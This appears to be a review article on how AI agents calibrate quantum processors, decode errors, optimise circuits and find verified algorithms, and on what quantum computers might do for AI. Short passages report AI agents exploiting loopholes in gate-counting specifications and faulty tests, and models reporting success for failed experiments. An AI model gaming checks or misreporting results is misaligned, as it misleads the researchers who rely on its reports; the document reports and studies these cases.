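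According to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体能自主生成并运行量子计算代码*, a Chinese news report, an agent from the French company Pasqal read papers on three physical phenomena, wrote programs to simulate them and ran the programs on a real quantum computer. One of the programs needed a good deal of human guidance before it made physical sense.

These were short demonstrations on small tasks. Xu and colleagues attempted a much larger task on a 112-qubit processor in Beijing. They began with a single qubit, where experts checked every measurement and a language model turned the successful ones into written procedures. They then extended the procedures on a 16-qubit chip, where the agent asked for help whenever it met an unfamiliar problem. Each procedure specifies what to measure, what counts as a good result, and which earlier step to return to if something looks wrong. For example, the agent saves a new setting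 only if the fitted curve explains more than 90% of the variation in the data.

The agent then worked on the 112-qubit processor, which has the same architecture as the 16-qubit chip. It calibrated 108 of the qubits in 4.7 hours, including 1.2 hours spent checking the wiring. Experts also characterised the processor by hand.

| | Experts | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole processor | 18–24 hours (estimate) | 4.7 hours |
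| Qubits with a valid T₁ | 112 | 108 |
| Qubits with a valid T₂ | 110 | 102 |
| Median T₁ | 95.7 microseconds | 96.2 microseconds |
| Median T₂ | 14.4 microseconds | 7.9 microseconds |

The difference in T₂ can be explained by tuning and does not mean that the agent damaged the qubits. The frequency of these qubits depends on a magnetic field, but at one setting, the "sweet spot", small changes in the field hardly affect it. The experts tuned each qubit to its sweet spot, while the agent only got near it. The agent's results were good enough to characterise the chip, but someone planning to use the qubits would probably want to tune them further.

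Xu and colleagues describe the run as free of human intervention, although the 1.2 hours for wiring include time people spent reconnecting cables. The run also covered only single qubits, and a quantum computer needs operations between qubits too, which are harder to calibrate.

Keeping a processor calibrated during regular use is a different test from setting it up once. *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that maintained a neutral-atom machine in Beijing for 90 days. The agent checked the lasers, aligned their beams with the atoms, calibrated single-qubit operations and searched through six settings for a two-qubit operation. It logged 877 runs, each a complete round of maintenance or a single task. Researchers set the goals, started the work and handled anything outside the written procedures.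 Ordinary software restricted dangerous actions, for example by limiting how far the agent could move a mirror in one step. Guo and colleagues tested whether this way of working is practical, and did not compare the agent's speed or decisions with those of people.

### When the result is unclear

The hardest part of calibration is often deciding whether a measurement worked. The MIT study illustrates this well because nobody had measured its chip before. Yankelevich and colleagues, whose group includes OpenAI staff, had GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, calibrate the chip. It had six separate qubits, four with fixed frequencies and two with tunable ones. The model found all six resonators, and researchers stepped in to improve only four of the 40 target measurements on the fixed-frequency qubits.

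One of the tunable qubits gave the agent much more trouble. The agent was trying to trace how the qubit's frequency changes with the magnetic field, but the signal was barely visible over much of the range. It found part of the curve and stopped when it couldn't get a good fit. After a researcher suggested a wider search, it produced a better scan, but then wrongly accepted a later one in which the qubit had probably moved outside the measured range. It found the rest of the curve only after the researcher pointed this out. The final plot still had two unexplained features, and judging whether such features matter takes experience.

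Three of the researchers from the Oxford study also worked on *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate test of this skill. *QCalEval* tested 18 AI models on 243 examples of calibration results from 22 kinds of experiment, using six types of question that ranged from describing a plot to diagnosing what went wrong and deciding what to do next. The best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 72.3 out of 100 when it had seen no examples beforehand. Models were much better at describing plots, where the top score was 90.9, than at interpreting them.

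The models' mistakes tended to be optimistic. When an experiment had used poorly chosen settings, they called the result normal 61% of the time. In the diagnosis questions, 85% of errors were reports of success for failed experiments. Such errors are worse than false alarms because they give every later step a wrong starting point, while a false alarm only requires repeating one measurement.

Examples helped the best models a great deal. When Cao and colleagues showed the models one labelled plot for each possible outcome, Gemini's diagnosis score rose from 71.2 to 89.8 and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 60.5 to 89.4. Several models with public weights got worse, apparently because they couldn't relate several examples to a new plot. However, the examples covered every outcome in the test, and a laboratory with a new design does not have such a complete set. About three-quarters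 of the samples were also simulated.

The leading models in the benchmark date from the first months of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. At MIT, Yankelevich and colleagues have seen agents improve with newer models, particularly at reading plots. NVIDIA, which led the benchmark, has also released a model trained specifically for calibration, which averaged 74.7 without examples. The Finnish manufacturer IQM has announced that it will use NVIDIA's models to calibrate its machines, according to Quantum Computing Report (2026), but the announcement includes no performance figures.

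Besides better vision, more reliable numerical analysis may help. In *Self-Specializing Vision-Language Transmon Chip Calibration in a Physics-Grounded Environment* (Tripathy and Krishnan, 2026), an agent calibrated a simulated superconducting chip. Hiding the plots from the agent did no harm when the measurement software supplied numerical summaries and a score for the quality of each fit. The plots mattered only when the researchers removed those numbers. On Guo and colleagues' neutral-atom machine, the agent sometimes reported that an experiment had failed after a single failed curve fit by a script it had written. Its decisions became more stable once the researchers made it use the laboratory's existing fitting program, which tries several starting points.

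Some facts are not in the data, so an AI agent has to ask for them. Guo and colleagues give the example of a laser that was 0.11 GHz away from its proper frequency in one reading and 0.57 GHz away seven seconds later. Someone was adjusting the laser by hand, but the readings looked like a worsening fault, and even complete knowledge of the laser would not have told an agent which it was.

Tripathy and Krishnan also used the simulated chip to test whether an agent can learn the peculiarities of one machine. After each calibration, a second language model wrote or revised a short note about the chip, such as a warning that one setting tended to go out of date. The researchers froze the chip, ran the agent with and without the new note, and kept the note only if it helped. They scored two-qubit operations by fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect operation. Over six rounds, the worst fidelity was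 0.678 without the notes and 0.787 with them.

The notes seem to have helped mainly by protecting against bad runs. When the agent could make very few measurements, the notes made almost no difference because it couldn't act on their advice. Tripathy and Krishnan also planted twelve kinds of hardware fault and found no clear case in which a note helped the agent repair one. The agent's normal recalibration already corrected the faults that new measurements could fix, and no measurement could fix the others, such as a broken link between two qubits. A real laboratory would find it harder to tell whether a note helps, because it can't stop a chip from changing between two runs of the same calibration.

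### Are agents faster than people?

The two most informative studies on superconducting chips seem to disagree about whether agents save time. Xu and colleagues report that their agent was four to five times as fast as calibration by hand. Yankelevich and colleagues say that agents usually take longer than experienced researchers, even when the agents reach the right answer.

Neither statement is a precise measurement. The MIT group describes its statement as anecdotal and gives no timings for the agent. The Beijing figure compares a measured 4.7 hours with an estimated 18 to 24 hours, and the measured run left four qubits uncalibrated. If an expert calibrated those four at about 14 minutes each, the total would rise to 5.7 hours and the speed-up would fall to between three and four times. Tuning every qubit to its sweet spot would reduce the speed-up further.

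Xu and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, in which one expert and the agent followed the same sequence on 16 randomly chosen qubits. The agent took 0.6 hours and the expert took 3.8, so the agent was about six times faster. Their results agreed on 14 of the qubits, and the results for the other two differed only in the strength of the readout signal. The test was small, but it is good evidence that an agent can do this job much faster than an expert.

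The MIT agent was slow partly because it was less prepared than the Beijing agent. The Beijing agent had detailed decision rules that experts had already refined on a chip of the same design, and its language model had received extra training on records of successful calibrations. The MIT agent also had written guidance, but it used a general-purpose model and had to make more of its own choices on an unfamiliar chip. Agents need more measurements when they pursue the wrong explanation or miss an obvious physical reason for a failure, which Yankelevich and colleagues say happens often.

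The two agents also had to meet different standards. In Beijing, the procedure could drop a qubit that failed its tests and continue with the rest, while at MIT a researcher kept asking for better scans of a faint signal until the result was acceptable. That kind of work is slow even for experienced researchers, who need about a day to characterise a set of fixed-frequency qubits and about a week for tunable ones.

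The most important difference is probably measurement time. The MIT agent made its measurements one after another, and each could take several minutes. Adding more agents would not have helped, because they would all have waited for the same instruments. The Beijing agent measured groups of qubits at the same time where the chip's wiring and layout allowed.

In a made-up example, a calibration needs 300 measurements of three minutes each. After each one, a person takes one minute to decide what to do next, while an agent takes two. The person needs 20 hours in total and the agent needs 25. Even an agent that decided instantly would need 15 hours for the measurements. By Amdahl's law, faster decisions alone could therefore speed up the task by a factor of at most 1.33.

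Now suppose the agent can measure ten qubits at once and decide about all ten in two minutes. It needs 30 five-minute rounds, or two and a half hours. This is eight times faster than the person, even though the agent still takes longer to make each decision. A person or a script could also measure qubits in parallel, but the person would have ten plots to inspect in every round, and the script could not handle the unusual ones. Agents may therefore be most useful on large chips, where there are too many plots for an expert to inspect.

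This also suggests that AI should be compared with existing automation as well as with an expert working by hand. Laboratories already have scripts for routine calibration, so the speed-up due to AI is its improvement over the best script combined with a person who handles the exceptions. None of these studies measures that improvement. Cao and colleagues at Oxford judged their agents to be about as efficient overall as a person, since the agents were slower at inspecting plots but faster at writing code. They acknowledged that the agents respond more slowly than conventional automation.

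An agent can also save calendar time without being fast, because it can run overnight. In the example with one measurement at a time, a person who starts at nine on Monday morning and works eight hours a day finishes on Wednesday afternoon. The slower agent finishes at ten on Tuesday morning. The MIT group already uses agents this way. In one case, an agent monitored a conventional program as it made 200 measurements over 12 hours, then investigated the points where measurements had failed.

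Agents can also work on several chips in the same refrigerator, as many as the cables and control electronics allow. Laboratories often make many nearly identical chips and have to measure them all to find the best one for an experiment. An agent does not shorten the time each chip takes, but it lets a group test more chips and so possibly find a better one.

Laboratories have to subtract the time it takes to prepare an agent from these savings. At MIT, it took several months to find out what information the agent needed. The effort is worthwhile if the same instructions work on many chips, and there is some evidence that they can. Xu and colleagues gave their agent a new procedure for a different 16-qubit chip, and it followed the procedure in all six trials. But the result depended heavily on the model. A version with different training sometimes went back to the old procedure, and two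 smaller models failed completely.

AI would save the most time on experiments that now take months to calibrate, but there is little evidence about these. The six MIT qubits were not connected to one another, and Yankelevich and colleagues call the measurements on them very simple compared with those for a new experiment on many qubits, where the qubits disturb one another and much of the work is writing new control software. They say that coding agents already shorten this work significantly, and they expect agents to save more time if they can test their code on the chip and compare the results with simulations. They have not yet measured how much sooner a new experiment would be ready.

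## AI in error correction, circuit design and quantum algorithms

Even a well-calibrated qubit is too unreliable for a long calculation. The most demanding applications need error rates of about one in ten billion, roughly ten million times lower than today's, according to *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (Acampora, Ambainis and colleagues, 2025). Error correction can reach those rates, but it takes many extra qubits. AI can reduce that number by improving error correction, and it can also find ways to do the same calculation with fewer operations. Both reduce the amount of hardware engineers have to build, so they could speed up the field even if engineers build no faster.

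### From alarms to corrections

The usual scheme for superconducting chips is the surface code. At code distance d it stores one logical qubit in a grid of d × d data qubits, with d² − 1 measure qubits in between. At distance 19, that makes 721 physical qubits. Error correction then repeats the same cycle:

1. Each measure qubit interacts with the data qubits next to it and shows whether a shared property of theirs is even or odd. This reveals errors without revealing the stored information, which a direct measurement would destroy.
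2. Software compares the result with the previous round. A change is a detection event, or alarm.
3. A program called a decoder infers from the alarms which errors probably happened. One faulty data qubit usually sets off two neighbouring alarms. A misread measure qubit sets off an alarm in the same place in two successive rounds.
4. The decoder works out whether the errors have flipped the logical qubit, and the software takes this into account from then on.

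Step 3 is hard because different errors can cause the same alarms. For example, a chain of faulty qubits sets off alarms only at its ends, and many chains can share the same ends. If the decoder picks the wrong chain, its correction can cause a logical error.

The decoder also has to keep up with the chip. Superconducting chips complete a round in about a microsecond. If a decoder needs two microseconds per round and the calculation has to wait for its answer after 1,000 rounds, the decoder takes another millisecond to catch up. During that millisecond, the chip produces 1,000 more rounds, which take two milliseconds to decode. The wait doubles each time the calculation stops for an answer, so the thirtieth wait lasts about six days.

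### Decoders that learn

The standard decoder, minimum-weight perfect matching, pairs up alarms by finding the most likely set of errors that could have caused them. It is fast but approximate, and it needs a detailed model of the chip's noise. A learned decoder is a neural network trained on millions of alarm patterns, each labelled with whether the logical qubit flipped. Most examples come from simulations, but researchers can finish the training with data from the real chip. The network can then learn which errors tend to occur together, even if no noise model includes that pattern.

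Google's AlphaQubit showed in 2024 that this works on experimental data. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) reports that its error suppression factor, the factor by which errors fall when the distance grows by two, was 2.18 at distance 5, compared with 2.04 for a strong matching decoder. But AlphaQubit took about 24 microseconds per round. Adding processors would not have helped much, because AlphaQubit gives a single answer for the whole experiment, whereas many decoders split the rounds into overlapping windows and work on several at once. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) tries to remove this limitation.

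Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*, introduced AlphaQubit 2, which can do most of its calculations for several rounds in parallel. In simulations at distance 23, it made 7.3 logical errors per hundred billion rounds, close to the rate of the best slow decoders. It was too slow for superconducting chips but fast enough for computers that use atoms or ions, whose rounds last about a millisecond. A smaller version kept up with superconducting chips up to distance 11, where it made about twice as many errors as the full version.

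A decoder must keep up with the measurements and also deliver its answer soon after the last one. The smaller AlphaQubit 2 can take hundreds of microseconds to do this, while plans for useful machines typically assume about 10. In *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction*, Jin, Yelin and Gu (2026) reduced this delay by designing a neural network and its hardware together. Their decoder, Rapids, runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. Many of its internal numbers are small integers, so a multiplication becomes a few shifts and additions. Each layer of the network also has its own part of the chip, so it can start on a new round while the next layer handles the previous one.

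| Decoder | Code distance | Physical qubits | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaQubit (2024) | 5 | 49 | about 24 microseconds |
| AlphaQubit 2, full version | 23 | 1,057 | under 100 microseconds |
| AlphaQubit 2, real-time version | 11 | 241 | under 1 microsecond |
| Rapids | 19 | 721 | under 1 microsecond |

Rapids delivers its answer in about 20 microseconds, or 13 with twice the hardware. In simulations, it made 240 times fewer errors than the only earlier decoder known to run in real time at distance 19. That decoder would need distance 31, or 1,921 physical qubits, to be as accurate. Rapids also made nearly ten times fewer errors than ordinary matching, which is more accurate than the earlier real-time decoder.

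These simulations assume noisy qubits somewhat better than today's, and they test only storage. Evidence from real chips is so far limited to small codes, but it covers operations as well as storage. *Modular Neural Decoder for Surface Code Memory and Logic on Superconducting Processors* (2026) reports a learned decoder that performed as well as or better than a matching decoder on storage and on lattice surgery, a way to perform operations between logical qubits. Its network was small enough to train on one graphics processor.

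### Learning to prevent errors

The alarms can also help prevent errors. When a chip's settings drift, engineers now stop the computation and recalibrate. Stopping would be a serious problem for calculations that last days or months, whether a person or an agent recalibrates. In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction*, Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind (2025) instead used the alarms to adjust the Willow chip's settings while error correction was running.

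The program makes small changes to more than a thousand control settings at once, runs some rounds of error correction with each set of changes, and counts the alarms raised by the error checks. It then shifts the settings towards the values that produced the fewest alarms. Each check depends only on nearby operations, which makes it possible to identify the changes that helped. On average, each check was connected to 302 settings, and each setting was connected to 18 checks. Alarms are far more frequent than logical errors, so counting them instead lets the program work with much less data.

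After experts calibrated the chip as well as they could, the program reduced logical errors by about another 20%. Combined with AlphaQubit 2, this gave 7.7 logical errors per 10,000 rounds at distance 7, then a record for the surface code. When the researchers deliberately made some settings drift, the program kept the logical error rate 2.4 times as stable as fixed settings did, and 3.5 times as stable when it also adjusted the decoder.

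A 20% improvement could grow with the size of the code. Under the formula L ∝ (p/t)^((d+1)/2), a 20% reduction in logical errors at distance 5 has the same effect as making physical errors about 7% rarer. At distance 25, the same 7% would reduce logical errors by about 62%.

The experiment consisted of many short runs, each starting from a fresh state. During a single long calculation, some of the program's trial settings would be worse than the current ones and would cause errors. Google's simulations suggest that the method can still work under these conditions, but the hardware experiment did not test this.

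### Cheaper circuits

An error-corrected quantum computer can do some operations with few resources, but an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of those. To do more, the quantum computer also needs a gate such as the T gate, which shifts the phase of a qubit by an eighth of a turn. Each T gate uses up a specially prepared state, and purifying these states takes many qubits. A T gate therefore uses about a hundred times the resources of a simple two-qubit operation, measured in qubits multiplied by time.

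Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor*, used reinforcement learning to remove T gates. Their program, AlphaTensor-Quantum, first separates out the cheap operations. In what remains, each T gate corresponds to a string u of zeros and ones, with one digit per qubit. The strings together define a cube of zeros and ones:

cube(i, j, k) = Σ uᵢ uⱼ uₖ (mod 2)

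The sum is over all the T gates, and "mod 2" means that an even total counts as 0 and an odd total as 1. Two circuits with the same cube do the same calculation, apart from operations that are easy to perform, so the task is to find fewer strings that give the same cube. For example, if a string appears twice, its two contributions cancel. This makes sense physically, because two T gates in a row amount to one of those easy operations.

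The program treats the search as a single-player game. On each move, it chooses a string, subtracts the string's contribution from the cube and loses one point. The game ends when the cube contains only zeros. The program loses fewer points for known shortcuts. For example, it loses two points instead of seven for seven moves that together form a Toffoli gate, a common three-qubit operation.

AlphaTensor-Quantum reduced the number of T gates needed for one multiplication used in code-breaking from 200 to 92. In about eight hours, it also halved the number in a standard addition circuit, matching a human design that had appeared more than a decade after the original circuit. Nobody had worked on the problem for that whole decade, so the difference in time doesn't show how much faster the program was than people. It performed poorly on circuits of more than 60 qubits, which it had to split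 into pieces. One adder ended up with 94 T gates, compared with 68 in the original.

Language-model agents have since let non-specialists do this kind of work. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest to improve a circuit for breaking elliptic-curve encryption. More than 100 people took part, most without a background in quantum computing, and they used AI coding agents to roughly halve the number of Toffoli gates. Experts had often spent months optimising a single part of such a circuit by hand. The contest worked because an ordinary computer could test each entry in seconds, which is possible only for certain kinds of circuit.

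Agents can also exploit a faulty test. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) had an agent build the tests and then try to exploit them before the search began. One early version would have accepted an incomplete circuit with half the resources actually required. The competing agents later reduced one resource measure by 73% compared with a standard method, but a simple rule could already beat that method.

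### Quantum algorithms with proofs

Large quantum algorithms are harder to check because no existing computer can run them. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) solved this with mathematical proof. Researchers at Google used the language of the proof checker Lean to specify what an algorithm had to do and how to count the resources it used. Teams of agents running on Gemini 4 then looked for algorithms that needed fewer resources and proved that they worked. The teams shared results on a wiki and criticised one another's ideas at scheduled online conferences. A separate program made sure that no agent had changed the problem.

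One of the problems, from laser fusion research, is to calculate how quickly the fuel slows down the helium nuclei that the reaction produces. These nuclei have to leave enough energy in the fuel to keep it burning. The agents found an algorithm for which the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates is 11.8 times smaller than for the best earlier one. Most of the reduction came from using the fact that no more than two electrons can occupy the same point. The earlier algorithm had to allow for impossible arrangements with many electrons close together. By ruling these out, the new one needs 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates. It also uses 4,338 logical qubits instead of 5,650.

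The agents also cut the computing resources needed for a calculation in photochemistry by a factor of 8.2 and for one in drug metabolism by a factor of 2.5. These improvements are proven, but the proofs only cover what the researchers specified. Some agents found loopholes in how a specification counted gates, and people had to close them. In *Lean-QuantumAlg*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tried to make this kind of review manageable. Once people had checked the shared framework, they needed to review less than 1% of the code for each of nine algorithms that AI had translated into Lean.

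AI has also contributed to theory. *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* proves that a quantum computer can outperform ordinary ones at a certain kind of optimisation. According to the paper's disclosure (2026), the central strategy of the proof emerged in an exchange with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, after the researchers had already worked extensively on the question. They then checked and substantially revised the model's drafts.

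### Designing the chips

Much less is known about AI in chip design. Acampora and colleagues say that companies routinely use machine learning to predict how a circuit will behave, inspect chips for defects, and arrange qubits and wires so that they disturb one another less. They rank this among the significant uses of AI in quantum technology, but companies rarely publish details because the methods are close to their trade secrets. A few academic results are public. *Artificial Intelligence for Quantum Computing* (Alexeev, Farag and colleagues, 2024) cites superconducting designs for multi-qubit operations that researchers found with AI and then demonstrated in experiments. This evidence is too limited to estimate how much AI speeds up companies' development of new chips.

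### How much sooner could a useful machine arrive?

Rapids needs 721 physical qubits where the earlier real-time decoder needs 1,921. If the number of good qubits in a machine doubles every two years, that saving could make a machine with a given number of logical qubits available almost three years sooner. The advantage would shrink to about one year if engineers could make ordinary matching fast enough, since it would need about 1,057 qubits at its simulated accuracy.

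Such a gain also happens only once. No decoder can extract more information than the checks provide, and AlphaQubit 2 is already close to the best possible accuracy in many simulations. Algorithms may have more room to improve, but no one can reliably predict how much.

Palsberg, Cong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Computer Science Challenges in Quantum Computing* that many of the main bottlenecks are moving from device physics alone to the design of whole systems, including software. If so, AI could speed up a larger share of the field. But they warn that progress in one part does not automatically produce a better machine.

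The improved fusion algorithm is far beyond current hardware. At 721 physical qubits per logical qubit, it would need more than three million physical qubits, not counting those that prepare T gates, while Willow has 105. Each run would also take about 100 billion T gates, whereas early error-corrected machines may manage about a million operations. Decoding with one FPGA per logical qubit, at about 250 watts each, would draw more than a megawatt, although custom chips might reduce this to about 43 kilowatts.

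*The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (Buchs, Beck and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of qubits, their error rates and how long they hold their state among the main obstacles. For superconducting machines, these depend on physical problems, including manufacturing differences and material defects that make constant calibration necessary. More qubits also need more control wiring, which takes up space and carries heat into the refrigerator. AI may suggest better materials and layouts, but engineers still need a new chip to test each one.

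## What quantum computers could do for AI

AI may bring useful quantum computers closer, but a feedback loop also requires those computers to improve AI. *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026) makes the most ambitious case that they will. Maria Spiropulu is a particle physicist at the California Institute of Technology, and Hartmut Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, so he has a stake in whether they do. Spiropulu and Neven predict that AI will run partly on quantum hardware by around the middle of this century, when the field will be a hundred years old.

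### The case for quantum AI

Spiropulu and Neven expect quantum computers to give AI new abilities. Factoring a 2,048-bit number would take an ordinary supercomputer trillions of years but a quantum computer only hours, and training a larger neural network is unlikely to close that gap. They also argue that physics determines which computations are possible, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful ones. This is a good reason to expect AI to have some use for quantum computers, but a weaker reason to expect them to do most of AI's work, because ordinary chips could remain faster and cheaper for most tasks.

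Researchers also hope that quantum computers will reduce the electricity and computation needed to train AI. Training a large language model takes about 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which a nuclear power plant produces in about ten hours. For a network with n weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and about n training examples, t rounds of training take about t × n² steps on an ordinary computer. Spiropulu and Neven describe a quantum algorithm that would train certain networks in about n + t × log(n) steps, where the first n steps load the data. With a trillion examples, one round would take about 10¹² steps instead of 10²⁴.

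Fewer steps would save energy only if the quantum computer did not draw too much power. At one megawatt, roughly what decoding alone might draw in a machine with 4,000 logical qubits, it would use 10 gigawatt-hours in about 14 months, so it would have to finish the training sooner than that. It would also need quantum random access memory (QRAM), which supplies many pieces of stored data at once in superposition. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build a reliable QRAM at an acceptable cost.

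### Linear algebra and the loading problem

Much of machine learning is linear algebra. To fit a simple model to data, for example, a computer may solve the equation Ax = b, where A and b contain the data and x contains the unknown weights. In 2008 Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd found a quantum algorithm, now called HHL, whose running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns. It stores the solution in amplitudes, so 20 qubits can hold about a million entries. Acampora and colleagues list four conditions for such an exponential speed-up:

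- The computer can quickly turn the data into a quantum state, which for ordinary data usually requires QRAM.
- The equations are stable, so that small errors in b don't cause large errors in x.
- The user can accept limited precision. Simple repeated measurement takes about 1/ε² runs to estimate a quantity to within ε, or 10,000 runs for a precision of 0.01.
- The user needs only a few facts about the solution. Reading out all N entries takes at least about N runs, which cancels the speed-up.

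Ordinary training data often fail the first condition. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) compared a graphics processor with an optimistic projection of a future quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits. The graphics processor can take in 10,000 gigabits per second and the quantum computer only one, so loading a terabyte of data would take 0.8 seconds on the first and more than two hours on the second. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers will suit large calculations on small amounts of data. Training a language model, by contrast, uses a very large amount of data.

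*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) estimated how the conditions affect runtime in practice. It examined a different proposal from the one Spiropulu and Neven describe. This proposal rewrites many steps of neural-network training, here 100, as one enormous set of linear equations for a quantum computer to solve. The estimates below assume that only 100 weights in the result matter.

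| Costs included | Network size at break-even | Running time at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | about 1,000 weights | about 30 years |
| Also loading and readout | about a million weights | about 10¹⁹ seconds |
| Also calculating gradients | about 10²¹ weights | more than 10²⁰ seconds |

Reading a result out of a quantum computer takes many runs because each measurement destroys the quantum state. To recover 100 weights to a precision of 0.01, the computer has to run the whole calculation about ten billion times.

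Gradients, which show how training should change each weight, are a separate problem because an ordinary computer has to calculate them before the quantum computer can start, and this takes time proportional to the number of weights. The quantum method does this once every 100 training steps instead of at every step, so it can be at most about 100 times faster than ordinary training. The exact break-even points are less reliable, because Wolf and colleagues assumed very fast quantum gates and a slow classical processor, which favours the quantum computer, but also used a less efficient quantum solver than the best known.

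### Classical algorithms that catch up

Fast loading can also help ordinary computers. Kerenidis and Prakash designed a quantum algorithm for recommending products to users that seemed exponentially faster than any classical method. Tang tried to prove that no classical algorithm could match it, but instead found one that nearly does and published it in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018).

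The quantum algorithm relies on a data structure that can quickly turn a row of user ratings into a quantum state. Tang realised that an ordinary computer can use the same data structure to pick entries at random, with probabilities proportional to their squares. If a user's ratings are 3, 4 and 0, the computer picks the first product 9/25 of the time and the second 16/25 of the time. Measuring the quantum state would give the same probabilities. If users fall into a few broad types, the computer can find the overall pattern from a modest number of these samples, without reading the whole table.

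Tang's first version was impractical because its running time depended on the 24th power of one property of the table. But it removed the exponential speed-up, and researchers then "dequantized" other quantum algorithms by finding classical algorithms that scale similarly with comparable access to the data. *Dequantizing Short-Path Quantum Algorithms* (2026) does this for a family of optimisation methods.

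Classical algorithms can catch up only so far. Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* that, in the hardest cases, a classical algorithm needs roughly the fourth power of the number of queries a quantum algorithm needs. If the quantum algorithm looks up the data 1,000 times, the classical one might need about a trillion look-ups. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the central result, so AI has helped establish what quantum computers could offer AI. A quartic speed-up could still be valuable, but the proof uses specially constructed matrices and does not count the work of building the data structures.

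### Loading data as a stream

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest theoretical reply to the loading objection. Its method, quantum oracle sketching, needs no QRAM because the quantum computer uses each piece of data once and then discards it.

Suppose a data set labels each of N items "yes" or "no", and the computer holds a superposition of all the items. Whenever a "yes" example arrives, the computer slightly rotates the phase of that item's amplitude. After M random examples, each item has come up about M/N times. If each rotation is πN/M, each "yes" item's rotations add up to about half a turn, which reverses the sign of its amplitude. Many quantum algorithms can use labels encoded this way.

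Zhao and colleagues proved that a small quantum computer can use this method to classify data or reduce them to a few important variables. An ordinary computer that processes the same stream needs exponentially more memory. In simulations with film reviews and data on gene activity in single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits replaced a classical memory 10,000 to a million times larger.

However, this is an advantage in memory, not necessarily in speed. A million times 60 is 60 million, and a laptop can easily store that many numbers. Zhao and colleagues accept that an ordinary computer with enough memory may be faster in practice. They expect the memory advantage to matter more with hundreds of logical qubits, when the equivalent classical memory could become impossibly large. This kind of classification is also much simpler than training a language model.

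### Search, optimisation and slow gates

Many AI problems involve searching many possibilities for the best one, such as a plan or a move in a game. Grover's algorithm can search N possibilities in about √N steps. This quadratic speed-up applies widely and does not require a large data set if a short program can test each possibility. The main obstacle is that each step of an error-corrected quantum computer is slow.

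Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, worked out when such a speed-up pays. Suppose the quantum computer has to run a test M times and an ordinary computer M² times. If one test takes a time t_Q on the quantum computer and t_C on the ordinary one, the quantum computer wins when

M × t_Q < M² × t_C, or M > t_Q / t_C

A very simple test might require 100 logical operations. At 170 microseconds per operation, a quantum computer needs 17 milliseconds to run it. An ordinary processor core needs about 0.33 nanoseconds per operation, or 33 nanoseconds for the test. Each test therefore takes the quantum computer about 520,000 times as long, so it is faster overall only on problems where it must run the test more than 520,000 times and an ordinary computer would have to check more than 270 billion possibilities. At the break-even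 point, both machines need 2.4 hours.

A search is easy to divide among many processors, however. With 3,000 of them, the ordinary computer is 3,000 times faster, so the break-even value of M and the time both rise by the same factor. The last row of the table applies the same method to a quartic speed-up, where the ordinary computer needs M⁴ tests.

| Speed-up | Ordinary processors | Quantum tests at break-even | Classical tests at break-even | Time |
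|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | 520,000 | 270 billion | 2.4 hours |
| Quadratic | 3,000 | 1.5 billion | 2.4 billion billion | 10 months |
| Quartic | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1.8 trillion | 20 seconds |

A realistic test would need many more than 100 operations. In an optimisation problem with 512 variables, Babbush and colleagues found a break-even time of 320 days against a single processor core. Hoefler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a specialised classical chip for comparison. For a quadratic speed-up to beat that chip within two weeks, each test could contain at most 0.2 of a 16-bit multiplication, too little for any useful test. A quartic speed-up would allow 2.8 million multiplications per test. Neven co-wrote the 2020 analysis, and Spiropulu and Neven also note that quadratic speed-ups need long running times.

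Better algorithms may change this. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) introduces new versions of quantum walks, the quantum counterpart of the random walks that ordinary computers use for sampling. On optimistic assumptions about hardware, they reduce the break-even time for one type of calculation from about 1,000 years to less than a day. The improvement comes from a speed-up that is greater than quadratic.

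*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists problems with these larger speed-ups. They include some optimisation problems, but only ones with special mathematical structure. For example, decoded quantum interferometry, the method in the GPT-5.6-assisted proof described earlier, finds better solutions to one algebraic problem than any known efficient classical algorithm. Acampora and colleagues report that on another problem it did better than general-purpose classical methods but worse than a specially designed one. It isn't clear how often AI developers face problems with the right structure.

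### Quantum models trained on data

Researchers can also use a quantum circuit as the model itself, rather than to speed up an ordinary model. In a variational model, the circuit has adjustable settings that work like a neural network's weights. Supporters hope that such circuits can represent patterns that ordinary networks cannot, but training them is difficult. In many large circuits, the gradients become too small to guide changes to the settings, a problem known as a barren plateau. Circuits that provably avoid barren plateaus are often easy to simulate on ordinary computers, which removes the reason to use a quantum one.

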